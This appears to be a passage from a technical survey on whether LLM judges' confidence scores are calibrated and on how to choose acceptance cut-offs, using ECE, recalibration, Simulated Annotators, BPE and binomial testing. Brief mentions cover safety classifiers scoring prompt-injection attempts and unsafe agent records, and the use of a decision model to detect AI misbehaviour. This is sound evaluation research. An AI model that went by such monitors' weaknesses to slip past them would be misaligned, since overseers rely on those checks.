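An LLM judge choosing between A and B resembles a model taking a multiple-choice test, and language models have estimated their accuracy well on such tests. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions with lettered options, including difficult ones. Calibration generally improved with model size and with examples in the prompt.

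*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) similarly found that on US medical licensing exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. One could reasonably expect a strong judge to be well calibrated too.

The most important difference is that Kadavath and colleagues studied base models, except in their RLHF experiment, while developers normally use instruction-tuned models as judges. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were much worse calibrated than base models on MMLU, so this difference matters even when the task stays the same.

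But the GPT-4 result suggests that the task matters too. GPT-4's confidence at the top of the scale was only 3 points too high on the medical questions, whereas GPT-4-turbo had an ECE of about 0.2 on human preferences. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ. Still, experts have agreed on the answer to an exam question, and the model may have learned it. A preference label depends on who gave it and what they valued, which the judge usually isn't told.

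The format probably isn't the main difference, because a pairwise judge also chooses among lettered options, and has even fewer of them. Jung and colleagues note that their results contradict earlier reports of good calibration on tasks with few possible labels.

The two sets of results also differ in how calibration relates to difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between accuracy and calibration error across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. Their models could be well calibrated on hard tasks, which requires giving lower probabilities. But Qwen2.5-14B's confidence scores hardly fell on harder benchmarks, so its calibration error grew as its agreement with the labels declined.

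A judge can also be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated at the scores that heuristic selection uses. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model whether proposed answers were true or false. The model was very well calibrated overall, but overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A user with a 90% target accepts only verdicts from the upper end of that scale.

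## Does a low calibration error make the rule safe?

A judge with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still miss the target agreement badly under heuristic selection. ECE averages the error over all verdicts, but the rule's success depends only on the verdicts above the cut-off. A large error among those can barely raise the ECE.

### How an average hides the error above the cut-off

Suppose a judge scores 800 verdicts at 0.70, and 70% of them match the human label. It scores another 200 at 0.95, and 80% of those match. The first group has no calibration error and the second is off by 0.15, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. That is about half the lowest ECE in Badshah and colleagues' main comparison of scores. But with a 90% target, the rule accepts only the 200 verdicts scored 0.95, of which 80% match the human label.

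By the bound given earlier, the gap above the cut-off can be as large as the ECE divided by the coverage, here 0.03 ÷ 0.20 = 0.15. An ECE therefore guarantees the target only if it is no larger than the slack times the coverage. With a slack of 5 points, the ECE must be at most 0.045 at 90% coverage and 0.01 at 20%. Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, the one result in which Badshah and colleagues' judges met the 90% target, fails even this test. Its ECE of 0.092 and coverage of 84.5% allow a gap of up to 10.9 points, which is more than any possible slack.

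A high ECE doesn't mean the rule will fail, either. If the 800 lower-scoring verdicts had a score of 0.60 but matched 80% of the time, and the 200 at 0.95 matched 95% of the time, the ECE would be 0.16. The rule would still reach its target, because all the calibration error would be below the cut-off.

Sorting scores into bins can hide errors too. Suppose the top bin runs from 0.9 to 1 and contains 100 verdicts at 0.92, of which 97 match, and 100 at 0.98, of which 93 match. The mean score and the agreement are both 95%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. A user with a 95% target accepts only the verdicts at 0.98 and gets 93% agreement.

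Tian and colleagues criticise ECE for overlooking the high-confidence region. They report an ECE of about 0.12 for both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, but the largest error in any single bin was 0.635 for Qwen3-235B and 0.400 for DeepSeek-R1. However, they consider the maximum single-bin error too sensitive to outliers, and the worst bin may lie well below the cut-off.

Their alternative, the TH-Score, considers only verdicts with confidence in the top or bottom tenth of the scale. It is (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × share, where accuracy is measured on those verdicts and share is their proportion of all verdicts. Qwen3-235B had the highest value, 0.175. A judge could get the same value with 90% accuracy and a 36% share, or with 75% accuracy and a 62% share. The TH-Score is useful for comparing judges, but a user with a 90% target needs to know the accuracy separately.

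### Models sold as calibrated

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, the first of what it calls System One models. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) explains that these models are built on large language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe trains Jev to make those probabilities match outcomes, so if any model's scores can safely be used as probabilities without checking, Jev's should be.

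Messoudi and Mansar tested this in October 2026 with Jev and three similar products: a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Respan's Span-01 and Upstage's Solar-Decide. For comparison, they also tested a safety classifier, a commercial document ranker, a simple statistical model, and Kev, a small open-weight decision model, before and after further training.

Four of the six datasets concern safety. WildGuardMix and Aegis contain harmful and harmless prompts, S-Labs contains attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, and ATBench contains records of AI agents acting safely or unsafely. The other two, SciDocs and StackOverflow, pair search queries with relevant and irrelevant documents.

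As in the earlier setting, the system allowed inputs whose harm score was below a cut-off τ and blocked the rest. It likewise discarded documents whose relevance score was below τ. The risk is the share of allowed inputs that were harmful, or of discarded documents that were relevant. The naive rule sets τ = α, where α is the highest risk the user will tolerate. This rule is heuristic selection applied to the chance of error.

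These results test the assumption behind heuristic selection, that a user can treat a score as a probability without checking it. They don't measure agreement with human preferences, because the decisions are binary with ground-truth labels and the system never abstains.

Jev's calibration depended heavily on the dataset. The table shows its ECE and the naive rule's results at a 15% risk limit.

| Dataset | ECE | Risk (limit 15%) | Harmless inputs allowed, or irrelevant documents discarded |
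|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.034 | 3.3% | 68.7% |
| ATBench | 0.076 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| StackOverflow | 0.099 | 8.1% | 25.1% |
| Aegis | 0.183 | 20.8% | 83.8% |
| S-Labs | 0.185 | 11.2% | 86.1% |
| SciDocs | 0.290 | 22.8% | 90.9% |

The ECE was a poor predictor of whether the rule would stay within its risk limit. It was nearly the same on Aegis and S-Labs, but the rule exceeded its limit on Aegis and stayed within it on S-Labs. ATBench had the second-lowest ECE and the highest risk, although that risk is based on only about six allowed inputs, two of them unsafe. A comparison between models on WildGuardMix is more reliable. GPT-6 Luna had an ECE of 0.103 and Solar-Decide 0.104, but their risks were 12.6% and 18.1%.

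### How often the naive rule exceeded its limit

Messoudi and Mansar compared the naive rule with a cut-off that had to pass a statistical test on labelled data. They tried six limits on all 47 combinations of model and dataset. If no cut-off passed, the system blocked or kept everything.

| Limit on risk | Naive rule: over the limit | Average excess (points) | Tested cut-off: over the limit | No cut-off passed |
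|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 14.0 | 0 of 10 | 37 |
| 10% | 22 of 38 | 11.2 | 1 of 20 | 27 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 9.8 | 1 of 24 | 23 |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 8.1 | 3 of 29 | 18 |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 2.0 | 4 of 34 | 13 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 0.5 | 3 of 36 | 11 |
| All | 105 of 250 (42%) | 7.1 | 12 of 153 (7.8%) | 129 |

The naive rule's totals leave out 32 settings in which it allowed or discarded nothing, so there was no risk to measure. The average excess counts a setting within its limit as zero.

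The overall failure rate of 42% understates how often the naive rule fails at stricter limits, because it includes the two loosest limits, which are easy to meet. For example, 44.4% of the WildGuardMix test prompts were harmful, so a system that allowed every prompt would meet a limit of 50%. At limits of 20% or less (target agreement of 80% or more), the naive rule failed in 88 of 156 settings, or 56%.

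The comparison models also lower the failure rate. The four commercial decision models exceeded the 15% limit in 18 of 24 cases. The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, never exceeded any limit in the 32 settings where its risk could be measured. Unlike the commercial models, it was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, usually 2,000. But it was often too cautious. At the 15% limit, it allowed only 1.5% of the safe ATBench records.

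The largest excess was 73 points, for Span-01 on Aegis with a limit of 5%, but the rule allowed only 2.6% of the harmless prompts, and the risk was calculated from about 23 prompts. Span-01's result on the same dataset with a 15% limit is stronger evidence. There the rule allowed 95.3% of the harmless prompts, but 60.9% of everything it allowed was harmful, only slightly below the 67% harmful share among all the test prompts.

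The two failure rates, 42% and 7.8%, come from different sets of cases, because the tested method returned no cut-off in many of the hardest ones. A fairer comparison uses only the 24 cases at the 15% limit where it did return one. The tested cut-off exceeded the limit in one of these cases, and the naive rule exceeded it in seven of the 23 whose risk could be measured. Much of the tested method's advantage therefore came from returning no cut-off when a model's scores were not good enough to use.

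Messoudi and Mansar also tried choosing a cut-off that stayed within the limit on the labelled data, without a statistical test. On new data, it exceeded the limit in 108 of 209 settings, even more often than the naive rule, but by only 1.2 points on average and at most 8.6. These misses are mostly chance variation, which is expected when a cut-off has no margin. The naive rule's misses were much larger because the scores were wrong.

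### When the rule is too strict

On WildGuardMix, where Jev was best calibrated, the naive rule was too strict instead. With a 15% risk limit, it allowed 68.7% of the harmless prompts at a risk of 3.3%. The tested cut-off allowed 96.8% at a risk of 12.8%, still within the limit. The naive rule therefore blocked nearly a third of the harmless prompts when it needed to block only about 3%. The earlier arithmetic predicts this kind of unnecessary blocking when scores are calibrated.

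The naive rule can also discard nothing when ECE is low. On StackOverflow, Kev had an ECE of 0.051 before further training, the second lowest of the eight models. None of its test scores were below 0.15, so the naive rule discarded no documents at that limit. Further training raised its ECE to 0.160 but also its AUROC, from 0.599 to 0.810. The tested method could then find a cut-off that removed 50.3% of the irrelevant documents at a risk of 13.4%. A user who chose between the two versions by ECE would have picked the earlier one, which was useless for this job.

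### Low calibration error with no power to rank

Human-preference data shows the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-70B's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.073, about half that of its predictive probability (0.138). But the verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.472, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.735 for predictive probability.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 80.2% of these pairs. If it had given every verdict a confidence of 0.80, its ECE would have been 0.002 and its AUROC exactly 0.5. Real verbalized scores vary, but if they vary at random around a level close to the judge's overall agreement, the ECE remains fairly low.

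Badshah and colleagues didn't test heuristic selection with verbalized confidence. It ranks verdicts so poorly that the accepted ones would probably match people about 80% of the time wherever the user put the cut-off. With predictive probability, the rule reached 85.5%, which also missed the 90% target but was better than accepting every verdict.

Verbalized confidence had an AUROC between 0.450 and 0.502 in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark tested, so choosing the score with the lower ECE would usually have meant choosing the one that couldn't rank verdicts.

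### Calibration on one kind of item and errors on another

A calibration error applies only to the items used to measure it. The panel of three LLM judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 on 100 claims where the evidence clearly pointed one way. The full test set also included 150 claims with conflicting evidence, and the panel wrongly took a side on 28 of them.

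The researchers accepted only verdicts for or against a claim that had a mean confidence of at least 0.90, which left 82 verdicts. Of these, 17 were wrong, an error rate of 20.7%. Sixteen of the 17 errors were on claims with conflicting evidence. At least 65 of the 66 accepted verdicts on one-sided claims were correct, so the cut-off was more than adequate for the claims on which the ECE was measured.

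A cut-off high enough to remove nearly all the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts. The problem would arise less often in practice than in the test set, where more than half the claims were conflicting. In the part of the source dataset that supplied most of the test set's other claims, only 38 of the 500 claims were conflicting. A judge of response pairs could have a similar weakness if a calibration test left out a type of pair that appears in actual use, such as ties.

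Demir found related confident errors in October 2026. Models had to choose from a list what a court had held in an earlier case, or answer that none of the options applied. In a pilot with 1,000 items, the ordinary text-writing version of GPT-6 Luna also gave its confidence. When the correct holding was missing, it still chose a listed holding 60% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong choices averaged 0.91.

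Here the ECE did indicate poor calibration, at 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. A cut-off of 0.90 still reduced the wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by letting a decision model veto GPT-6 Luna's answers. Demir adds that a user would need labelled data to find such a cut-off. The pilot shows that a fixed cut-off can reduce errors even with badly calibrated scores, but not that it would achieve a chosen level of agreement.

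### What recalibration changes

If the scores are wrong, a user can try to correct them before applying the rule, which is called recalibration. The user collects verdicts with human labels, compares the scores with actual agreement, and fits a formula or curve that converts each raw score into a new one.

Temperature scaling uses a single number, T, and replaces each score s with

σ(logit(s) ÷ T),

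where logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1−s)) and σ is the function that reverses it. A value of T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. The user chooses the T that makes the labels most probable. Platt scaling is more flexible, using σ(a × logit(s) + b), so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits a set of rising steps to the observed agreement.

The table applies two of these methods to the judge from the start of this section, assuming the labelled verdicts show exactly the agreement given there. The best T is about 1.52.

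| Verdicts | Agreement | Raw score | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.636 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.80 |

Isotonic regression corrects both groups exactly. Temperature scaling has to apply the same T to both, so it lowers the first group's scores too far and the second's not far enough. This raises the ECE from 0.03 to 0.066 but makes the rule safer. With a 90% target, the rule now accepts nothing instead of accepting 200 verdicts that miss the target. With an 85% target, it still accepts those 200, and 80% of them agree with humans.

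Neither method can produce a set of this judge's verdicts with 90% agreement, because its best group only reaches 80%. Recalibration corrects the level of the scores but doesn't improve their order. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing conversion of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can give different raw scores the same new value, which loses some of the order but never improves it.

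A cut-off of 0.90 on the new scores is therefore the same as some other cut-off on the raw ones. Recalibration can correct a badly placed cut-off, which was the main problem for the three larger judges on MT-Bench. It can't help much on HH-RLHF, where the scores hardly ranked the verdicts. There, accurate recalibration would move nearly every score close to the judge's overall agreement, and a cut-off above that level would accept almost nothing.

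The choice of method also affects the error above the cut-off. Rossellini and colleagues prove a finite-sample upper bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error after isotonic regression. For Platt scaling, they give a counterexample in which the error remains however much data the user collects, because Platt scaling can fit only curves of one general shape and the true relation between score and agreement may have a different shape.

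### Why a correction may not carry over to new data

Recalibration requires labels, and avoiding them is the main attraction of heuristic selection. Afrin and Shihab show why labels from the new task are necessary. Suppose a judge gives the same score to every item on a new task. Its verdicts might be right 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and the unlabelled data would look identical in both cases. Any method without labels must therefore produce the same corrected score for both, and even the safest choice, 0.50, is wrong by 0.25 either way.

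A user might want to reuse a correction from an old, labelled task. The table gives more of Afrin and Shihab's results on such transfers, for eight small judges. A correction counts as harmful if the Brier score was worse with it than with the raw scores.

| Correction | Labels from | ECE on the new task | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | One old task | 0.281 | 13% |
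| Isotonic regression | One old task | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | One old task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven old tasks | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | New task (16 labels) | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | New task (16 labels) | 0.257 | 12% |

Temperature scaling carried over better than the more flexible methods, probably because its single parameter can't fit the quirks of one task as closely. Each old task supplied only 24 labelled items, which is very few for isotonic regression, so its theoretical advantage may appear only with much more data. The difference between 13% and 9% is well within statistical uncertainty. The remaining ECE of about 0.25 would be far too high to guarantee anything under heuristic selection, although these figures are rough because the test sets had only 24 items.

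Corrections fitted on one task and reused on another did worse with stronger judges. For four stronger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on an old task made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average, while using 16 labels from the new task improved them. Stronger judges started with more accurate scores, so a wrong correction could do more damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model among these judges.

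The researchers also tried giving more weight to old items that resembled the new task. This made no difference because the tasks had so little in common that a simple classifier could almost always identify a question's task from its wording.

Better scores didn't always lead to better decisions either. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a score of at least 0.5 and set a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks had reduced the average Brier score in the transfer tests, but here it pushed many scores below the cut-off. Coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

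## Does a better confidence score rescue the fixed cut-off?

A better confidence score rescues the fixed cut-off in only a few cases. Two improved scores, Simulated Annotators and Bidirectional Preference Entropy, greatly reduce a judge's calibration error, but the remaining error is usually too large for a fixed cut-off to reach the target agreement. Another approach trains a small network to rank verdicts. It ranks them better, but its scores aren't meant to be probabilities, so a cut-off of 0.90 doesn't correspond to 90% agreement.

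### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues designed this score to imitate a panel of people. The prompt shows the judge K examples of one annotator's past choices and asks it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair. The user repeats this for N annotators, averages the probabilities of each label, and takes the largest average:

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, Eⱼ),

where Eⱼ is the set of examples from annotator j. The label with the largest average is the verdict. With K and N both set to 5, as in most of the experiments, the method needs 25 labelled examples and runs the judge five times per pair.

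Suppose four of the five prompts give response A a probability of 0.98 and the fifth gives it 0.20. The score is (4 × 0.98 + 0.20) ÷ 5 = 0.824, so a cut-off of 0.90 rejects the verdict. Any single prompt that favours B keeps the score for A below 0.90, because that prompt gives A less than 0.5 and the other four give it at most 1 each, for a total below 4.5.

| Judge | Dataset | ECE, predictive probability | ECE, Simulated Annotators | AUROC, predictive probability | AUROC, Simulated Annotators |
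|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.642 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4-turbo | TL;DR | 0.196 | 0.039 | 0.731 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.293 | 0.058 | 0.581 | 0.632 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TL;DR | 0.228 | 0.043 | 0.653 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.374 | 0.075 | 0.457 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 0.306 | 0.103 | 0.613 | 0.654 |

Both the level and the order of the confidence scores improved for every judge. Agreement with people also rose, but most of the reduction in ECE came from lower confidence. For GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, agreement rose by 2.8 percentage points, while the upper limit on mean confidence (agreement plus ECE) fell from 0.956 to 0.827.

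### Random labels bring most of the gain

Jung and colleagues tested whether the annotators' preferences mattered by keeping the example pairs but assigning their labels at random. GPT-4-turbo's ECE was then 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR, so random labels achieved about 85% of the full method's reduction in ECE on the first dataset and 75% on the second. Using the majority's label for each example gave ECEs of 0.106 and 0.062.

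Random labels contain no information about what anyone prefers, so most of the gain can't come from learning annotators' tastes. Averaging over five prompts may cancel out some of the judge's instability, or a model that has just seen inconsistent choices may become less certain about the next one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the random-label version also used five prompts.

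Another result from the study suggests that averaging alone isn't enough. The researchers had Mistral-7B write 20 pieces of reasoning for each pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. ECE was 0.292 on AlpacaEval and 0.275 on TL;DR, far above the 0.075 and 0.103 that Simulated Annotators achieved with five runs. This is only indirect evidence that the examples themselves lower the judge's confidence, because the test varied the reasoning rather than the prompt.

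A larger panel also barely improves the ordering. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* compared the full panel with a prompt based on one randomly chosen annotator. Across five judges and four datasets, their AUROC values never differed by more than about 0.02.

A user with no human labels might still get most of the improvement in calibration by using example pairs with random labels, although Jung and colleagues tested this only with GPT-4-turbo.

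### Asking in both orders

Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE), from Badshah and colleagues, targets position bias, one of the causes of overconfidence. The judge sees each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The user takes the probability of the same response both times and averages the two:

p̄ = ½ (probability of A when A is first + probability of A when A is second).

If p̄ is above 0.5 the verdict is A, and otherwise it is B. The confidence score is the larger of p̄ and 1−p̄.

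Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.98 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. A user who ran only the first order would accept the verdict at a cut-off of 0.90. BPE averages the two probabilities to 0.69 and rejects it. When the preferred response changes with the order, one probability is below 0.5 and the other is at most 1, so the average is below 0.75 and the verdict cannot pass. A verdict passes only if both orders give the same response a probability of at least 0.80.

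BPE can't detect an error that the judge makes in both orders. If the judge gives A probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96 in the two orders and people prefer B, the score is 0.97 and the verdict is wrong.

The name comes from the uncertainty score that the researchers use to choose their own cut-offs, which is the entropy of p̄:

s(x) = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1−p̄) ln(1−p̄)].

Entropy ranks verdicts in the same order as the confidence score, but on a different scale. It is 0 for a certain verdict and about 0.69 for an even split, and a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to an entropy of 0.325. Heuristic selection therefore has to use the confidence score, not entropy.

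BPE needs no human labels and only two runs per pair, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities. With BPE, ECE ranged from 0.062 to 0.174 in the main comparisons and was lowest on RewardBench, where the judges already agreed with people most often. On JudgeBench, ECE was still 0.174 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.232 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The researchers also tested Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare responses. With BPE, its ECE was only 0.039 on RewardBench, but 0.139 on MT-Bench and 0.151 on Chatbot Arena. It agreed with people on 90.4% of all RewardBench pairs, so a user with a 90% target wouldn't have needed a cut-off there.

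### Simulated Annotators on newer judges

Badshah and colleagues also ran Simulated Annotators on their two smaller Qwen judges. The method was less well calibrated than in the original study, with an ECE of 0.103 to 0.182 across three benchmarks. It was still better calibrated than predictive probability in all six comparisons. But it ranked the verdicts less well than predictive probability every time, with an AUROC of 0.594 to 0.689, compared with 0.658 to 0.739.

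The researchers counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, so this wasn't an exact replication. With five votes and two labels, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If all five prompts favour A with a probability of 0.70, the original method gives a score of 0.70 and the vote count gives 1. Any cut-off above 0.8 accepts the unanimous verdicts and no others, so a user who asks for 85% agreement gets the same set as one who asks for 99%.

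The vote count probably explains the weaker ranking. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* averaged the probabilities, as in the original method, and got a higher AUROC than with predictive probability in 17 of 20 comparisons, including most with Qwen judges. It doesn't report ECE, so its results don't show whether calibration was also good.

The same study found that agreement did not rise steadily with the Simulated Annotators score when GPT-4 was the judge. With Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, raising the cut-off sometimes lowered agreement on the accepted pairs. A user who raises the cut-off after missing the target could therefore lower agreement further.

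### A score trained to rank

The paper's solution is to learn the score from labelled data. For each pair, the method prompts the judge with every non-empty subset of each simulated annotator's examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five annotators require up to 155 runs of the judge. A small neural network takes the resulting probabilities for the first response and produces one number between 0 and 1.

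The researchers trained a separate network for each judge and dataset, using about 3,000 additional examples per dataset. Training compares a verdict that matched the human label with one that didn't. If C is the network's score, the ranking loss for these two verdicts is

1 if C(match) < C(mismatch) + γ, and 0 otherwise.

When the margin γ is 0, the average loss is the share of such comparisons in which the network scores the mismatch above the match. A positive margin also penalizes comparisons in which the match leads by less than γ. For example, scores of 0.62 for the match and 0.58 for the mismatch give a loss of 0 at γ = 0, but a loss of 1 at γ = 0.10.

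A larger margin separates the two kinds of verdict more clearly, but more comparisons fail to meet it. The researchers prove a bound on how often the network will misrank new verdicts, and one part of this bound shrinks as the margin grows. Training therefore minimises

average ranking loss + β × (size of the network's weights ÷ γ),

and adjusts γ along the way. Because a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 gives the network no direction in which to improve, training replaces it with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(−(d−γ)/0.1)), where d is the match's score minus the mismatch's.

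The learned score had the highest AUROC in all 20 comparisons, with values between 0.64 and 0.79. For Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, the learned score reached 0.681, while predictive probability was close to chance at 0.526.

But nothing in the training ties a score of 0.90 to 90% agreement, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Suppose three groups of verdicts match people's verdicts 85%, 70% and 50% of the time. Scores of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated, but adding 0.10 to each would leave the loss unchanged. With a 90% target, heuristic selection would accept nothing using the calibrated scores. Using the raised scores, it would accept the top group, which matches people's verdicts only 85% of the time.

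Even the distances between scores aren't differences in probability. With no margin and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern, the smooth loss is lowest when

C = 0.1 × ln(p ÷ (1−p)) + a constant,

where p is the chance that the verdict matches the human label. Verdicts with chances of 95% and 60% would then be about 0.25 apart instead of 0.35, and the constant could take any value that keeps the scores between 0 and 1.

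Someone using this score must therefore choose the cut-off on labelled data, as the researchers did, or first convert the scores to probabilities, which also takes labels. Training the score also requires human labels to determine which verdicts matched, so it loses the main attraction of heuristic selection, which is that it needs no labels.

### Is the remaining error small enough?

At a 90% target, the rule can work only if the overconfidence gap on the accepted verdicts is at most 10 percentage points. GPT-4-turbo with Simulated Annotators has an ECE below 0.10 on both datasets, so the rule could work there. With BPE, ECE is above 0.10 in 10 of the 12 main results. However, ECE is measured over all the verdicts, so the gap on the accepted ones may differ.

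Badshah and colleagues don't report how many verdicts get a BPE score of 0.90 or above, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the mean score equals agreement plus ECE, that accepted scores average 0.99, and that rejected scores average 0.70. The same assumptions overestimate coverage by 1 to 5 points in all 12 results for predictive probability, where the true coverage is known.

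For MT-Bench, the table compares this estimate with the coverage at which BPE's most confident verdicts reached about 90% agreement. The researchers used labelled data to find that coverage.

| Judge | Agreement, all pairs | ECE with BPE | Estimated coverage at a cut-off of 0.90 | Coverage at about 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 0.143 | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.6% | 0.174 | 83% | 50% |
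| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.4% | 0.172 | 88% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.7% | 0.145 | 73% | 54% |

For every judge, the rule would accept far too many verdicts to keep agreement at 90%. The same is true of all four judges on Chatbot Arena. These eight results would still miss the target if the rejected scores averaged 0.80 instead of 0.70. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would probably reach the target. Only Llama reached it with predictive probability, so BPE would bring perhaps one more of the 12 results up to the target.

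However, the misses would be smaller than with predictive probability. At the estimated coverage, Llama-3.1-70B's disagreement with humans on MT-Bench would be between 10% and 15%, compared with 18.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's would be between 15% and 20%, compared with 25.1%.

Simulated Annotators came closer with GPT-4-turbo. About 89% of the verdicts scored between 0.9 and 1 on AlpacaEval matched the human label, according to a chart by Jung and colleagues. A user with a 90% target would have missed it by about one point, which could be due to chance.

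On TL;DR the ECE was lower still, at 0.039, so the rule may well have reached the target there, but the ECE doesn't guarantee it. If the accepted scores averaged 0.95, the slack would be 5 points, and an ECE of 0.039 would guarantee the target only at a coverage of 78% or more. But the overall mean score was at most 0.827, which limits coverage to about 73%.

### The missing direct test

None of the three studies that tested heuristic selection clearly combined it with an improved score. Badshah and colleagues used only predictive probability, and the other two studies don't name their score. Testing the combination would take little work, since the researchers already have the scores and the human labels and would only need to report coverage and agreement at a cut-off of 1−α.

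The closest evidence comes from Messoudi and Mansar's safety and document-filtering tasks, where two models learned their scores from labelled examples of the same tasks. One, a logistic regression, never exceeded its risk limit. The other, Kev, exceeded a 15% limit on three of the six datasets after training on about 10,000 examples, by at most 2.7 percentage points. Training the scores on the task can therefore make the fixed cut-off work, or nearly work, but only for a user who has labelled examples.

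A score that is well calibrated across many tasks may still be poorly calibrated on the user's own task. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used TypeSafe's decision model to detect misbehaviour by AI systems, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047 when it pooled its benchmarks. The median ECE within single benchmarks was 0.168, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have shown 0.074 by chance. The scores were still useful for ranking decisions, since keeping the more confident half raised median accuracy from 79.3% to 93.3%.

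## How can a cut-off be chosen without assuming calibration, and when does that fail too?

A user who chooses the cut-off on a calibration set only needs the confidence score to rank reliable verdicts above unreliable ones, not to be a true probability. But a few hundred labels give an uncertain estimate of disagreement, and methods for choosing the cut-off differ mainly in how they handle that uncertainty.

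### Three rules applied to the same labels

Suppose a user labels 500 pairs, wants 90% agreement (so α is 0.10), and considers two cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed disagreement | Upper bound (δ = 0.10) | Disagreements − α × accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 8.9% | −10 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.1% | −4 |

The simplest rule is to use the lowest cut-off at which observed disagreement is below α. This gives a cut-off of 0.90, but it treats the observed rate, which is a point estimate, as if it were the true rate.

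Jung and colleagues instead ask how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the true disagreement at a cut-off is R, the number of disagreements among n accepted items follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound is

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ observed disagreements) ≥ δ,

and a cut-off passes if R⁺ is at most α. Here δ is again the permitted share of failures: at most that share of calibration sets should produce a cut-off whose true disagreement exceeds α.

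When δ is 0.10, only the cut-off of 0.97 passes. If true disagreement were exactly 10%, a sample of 300 would contain 20 or fewer disagreements only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A sample of 400 would contain 36 or fewer about 28% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

The third rule is SCOPE, from Badshah and colleagues. A cut-off passes if

disagreements − α × accepted ≤ −1.

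Each correct verdict adds 0.1 to a running total, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must end at 1 or more. This minimum is meant to cover the worst effect a single new verdict could have. Both cut-offs pass, and SCOPE uses 0.90 because it accepts more verdicts. SCOPE is designed to keep disagreement at or below α on average over calibration sets, whereas the binomial rule is designed to do so in at least 90% of them.

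SCOPE's condition is very close to the point estimate. With 400 accepted items, SCOPE and the point estimate both allow 39 disagreements, while the binomial test allows 31. The binomial test therefore gives this user 60% coverage, while the other two give 80%. A guarantee that holds on average might satisfy a team that runs many evaluations, each with a fresh calibration set, but the binomial test is better suited to a single large job.

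### Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order

In practice, a search tests many cut-offs, and each extra test adds a chance that a bad one passes by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 cut-offs, each would have to pass at the 0.001 level, and even the cut-off of 0.97 in the example would fail.

Jung and colleagues avoid this problem with fixed-sequence testing. The user lists the cut-offs from highest to lowest before looking at the labels, tests each in that order at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and uses the last cut-off that passed.

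This is enough because the procedure can end on a bad cut-off, one whose true disagreement exceeds α, only if the first bad cut-off on the list passes. The chance of that is at most δ. Later cut-offs add no risk, because the procedure reaches them only if the first bad one has already passed.

The argument holds only if the user fixes the list without using the labels. A user who tries five prompts on the same calibration set and keeps the one with the best result has run five searches, so the stated δ no longer applies.

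### How many labels the test needs

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. With no disagreements among n accepted items, the binomial probability is (1−R)ⁿ, so a cut-off can pass only if

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1−α).

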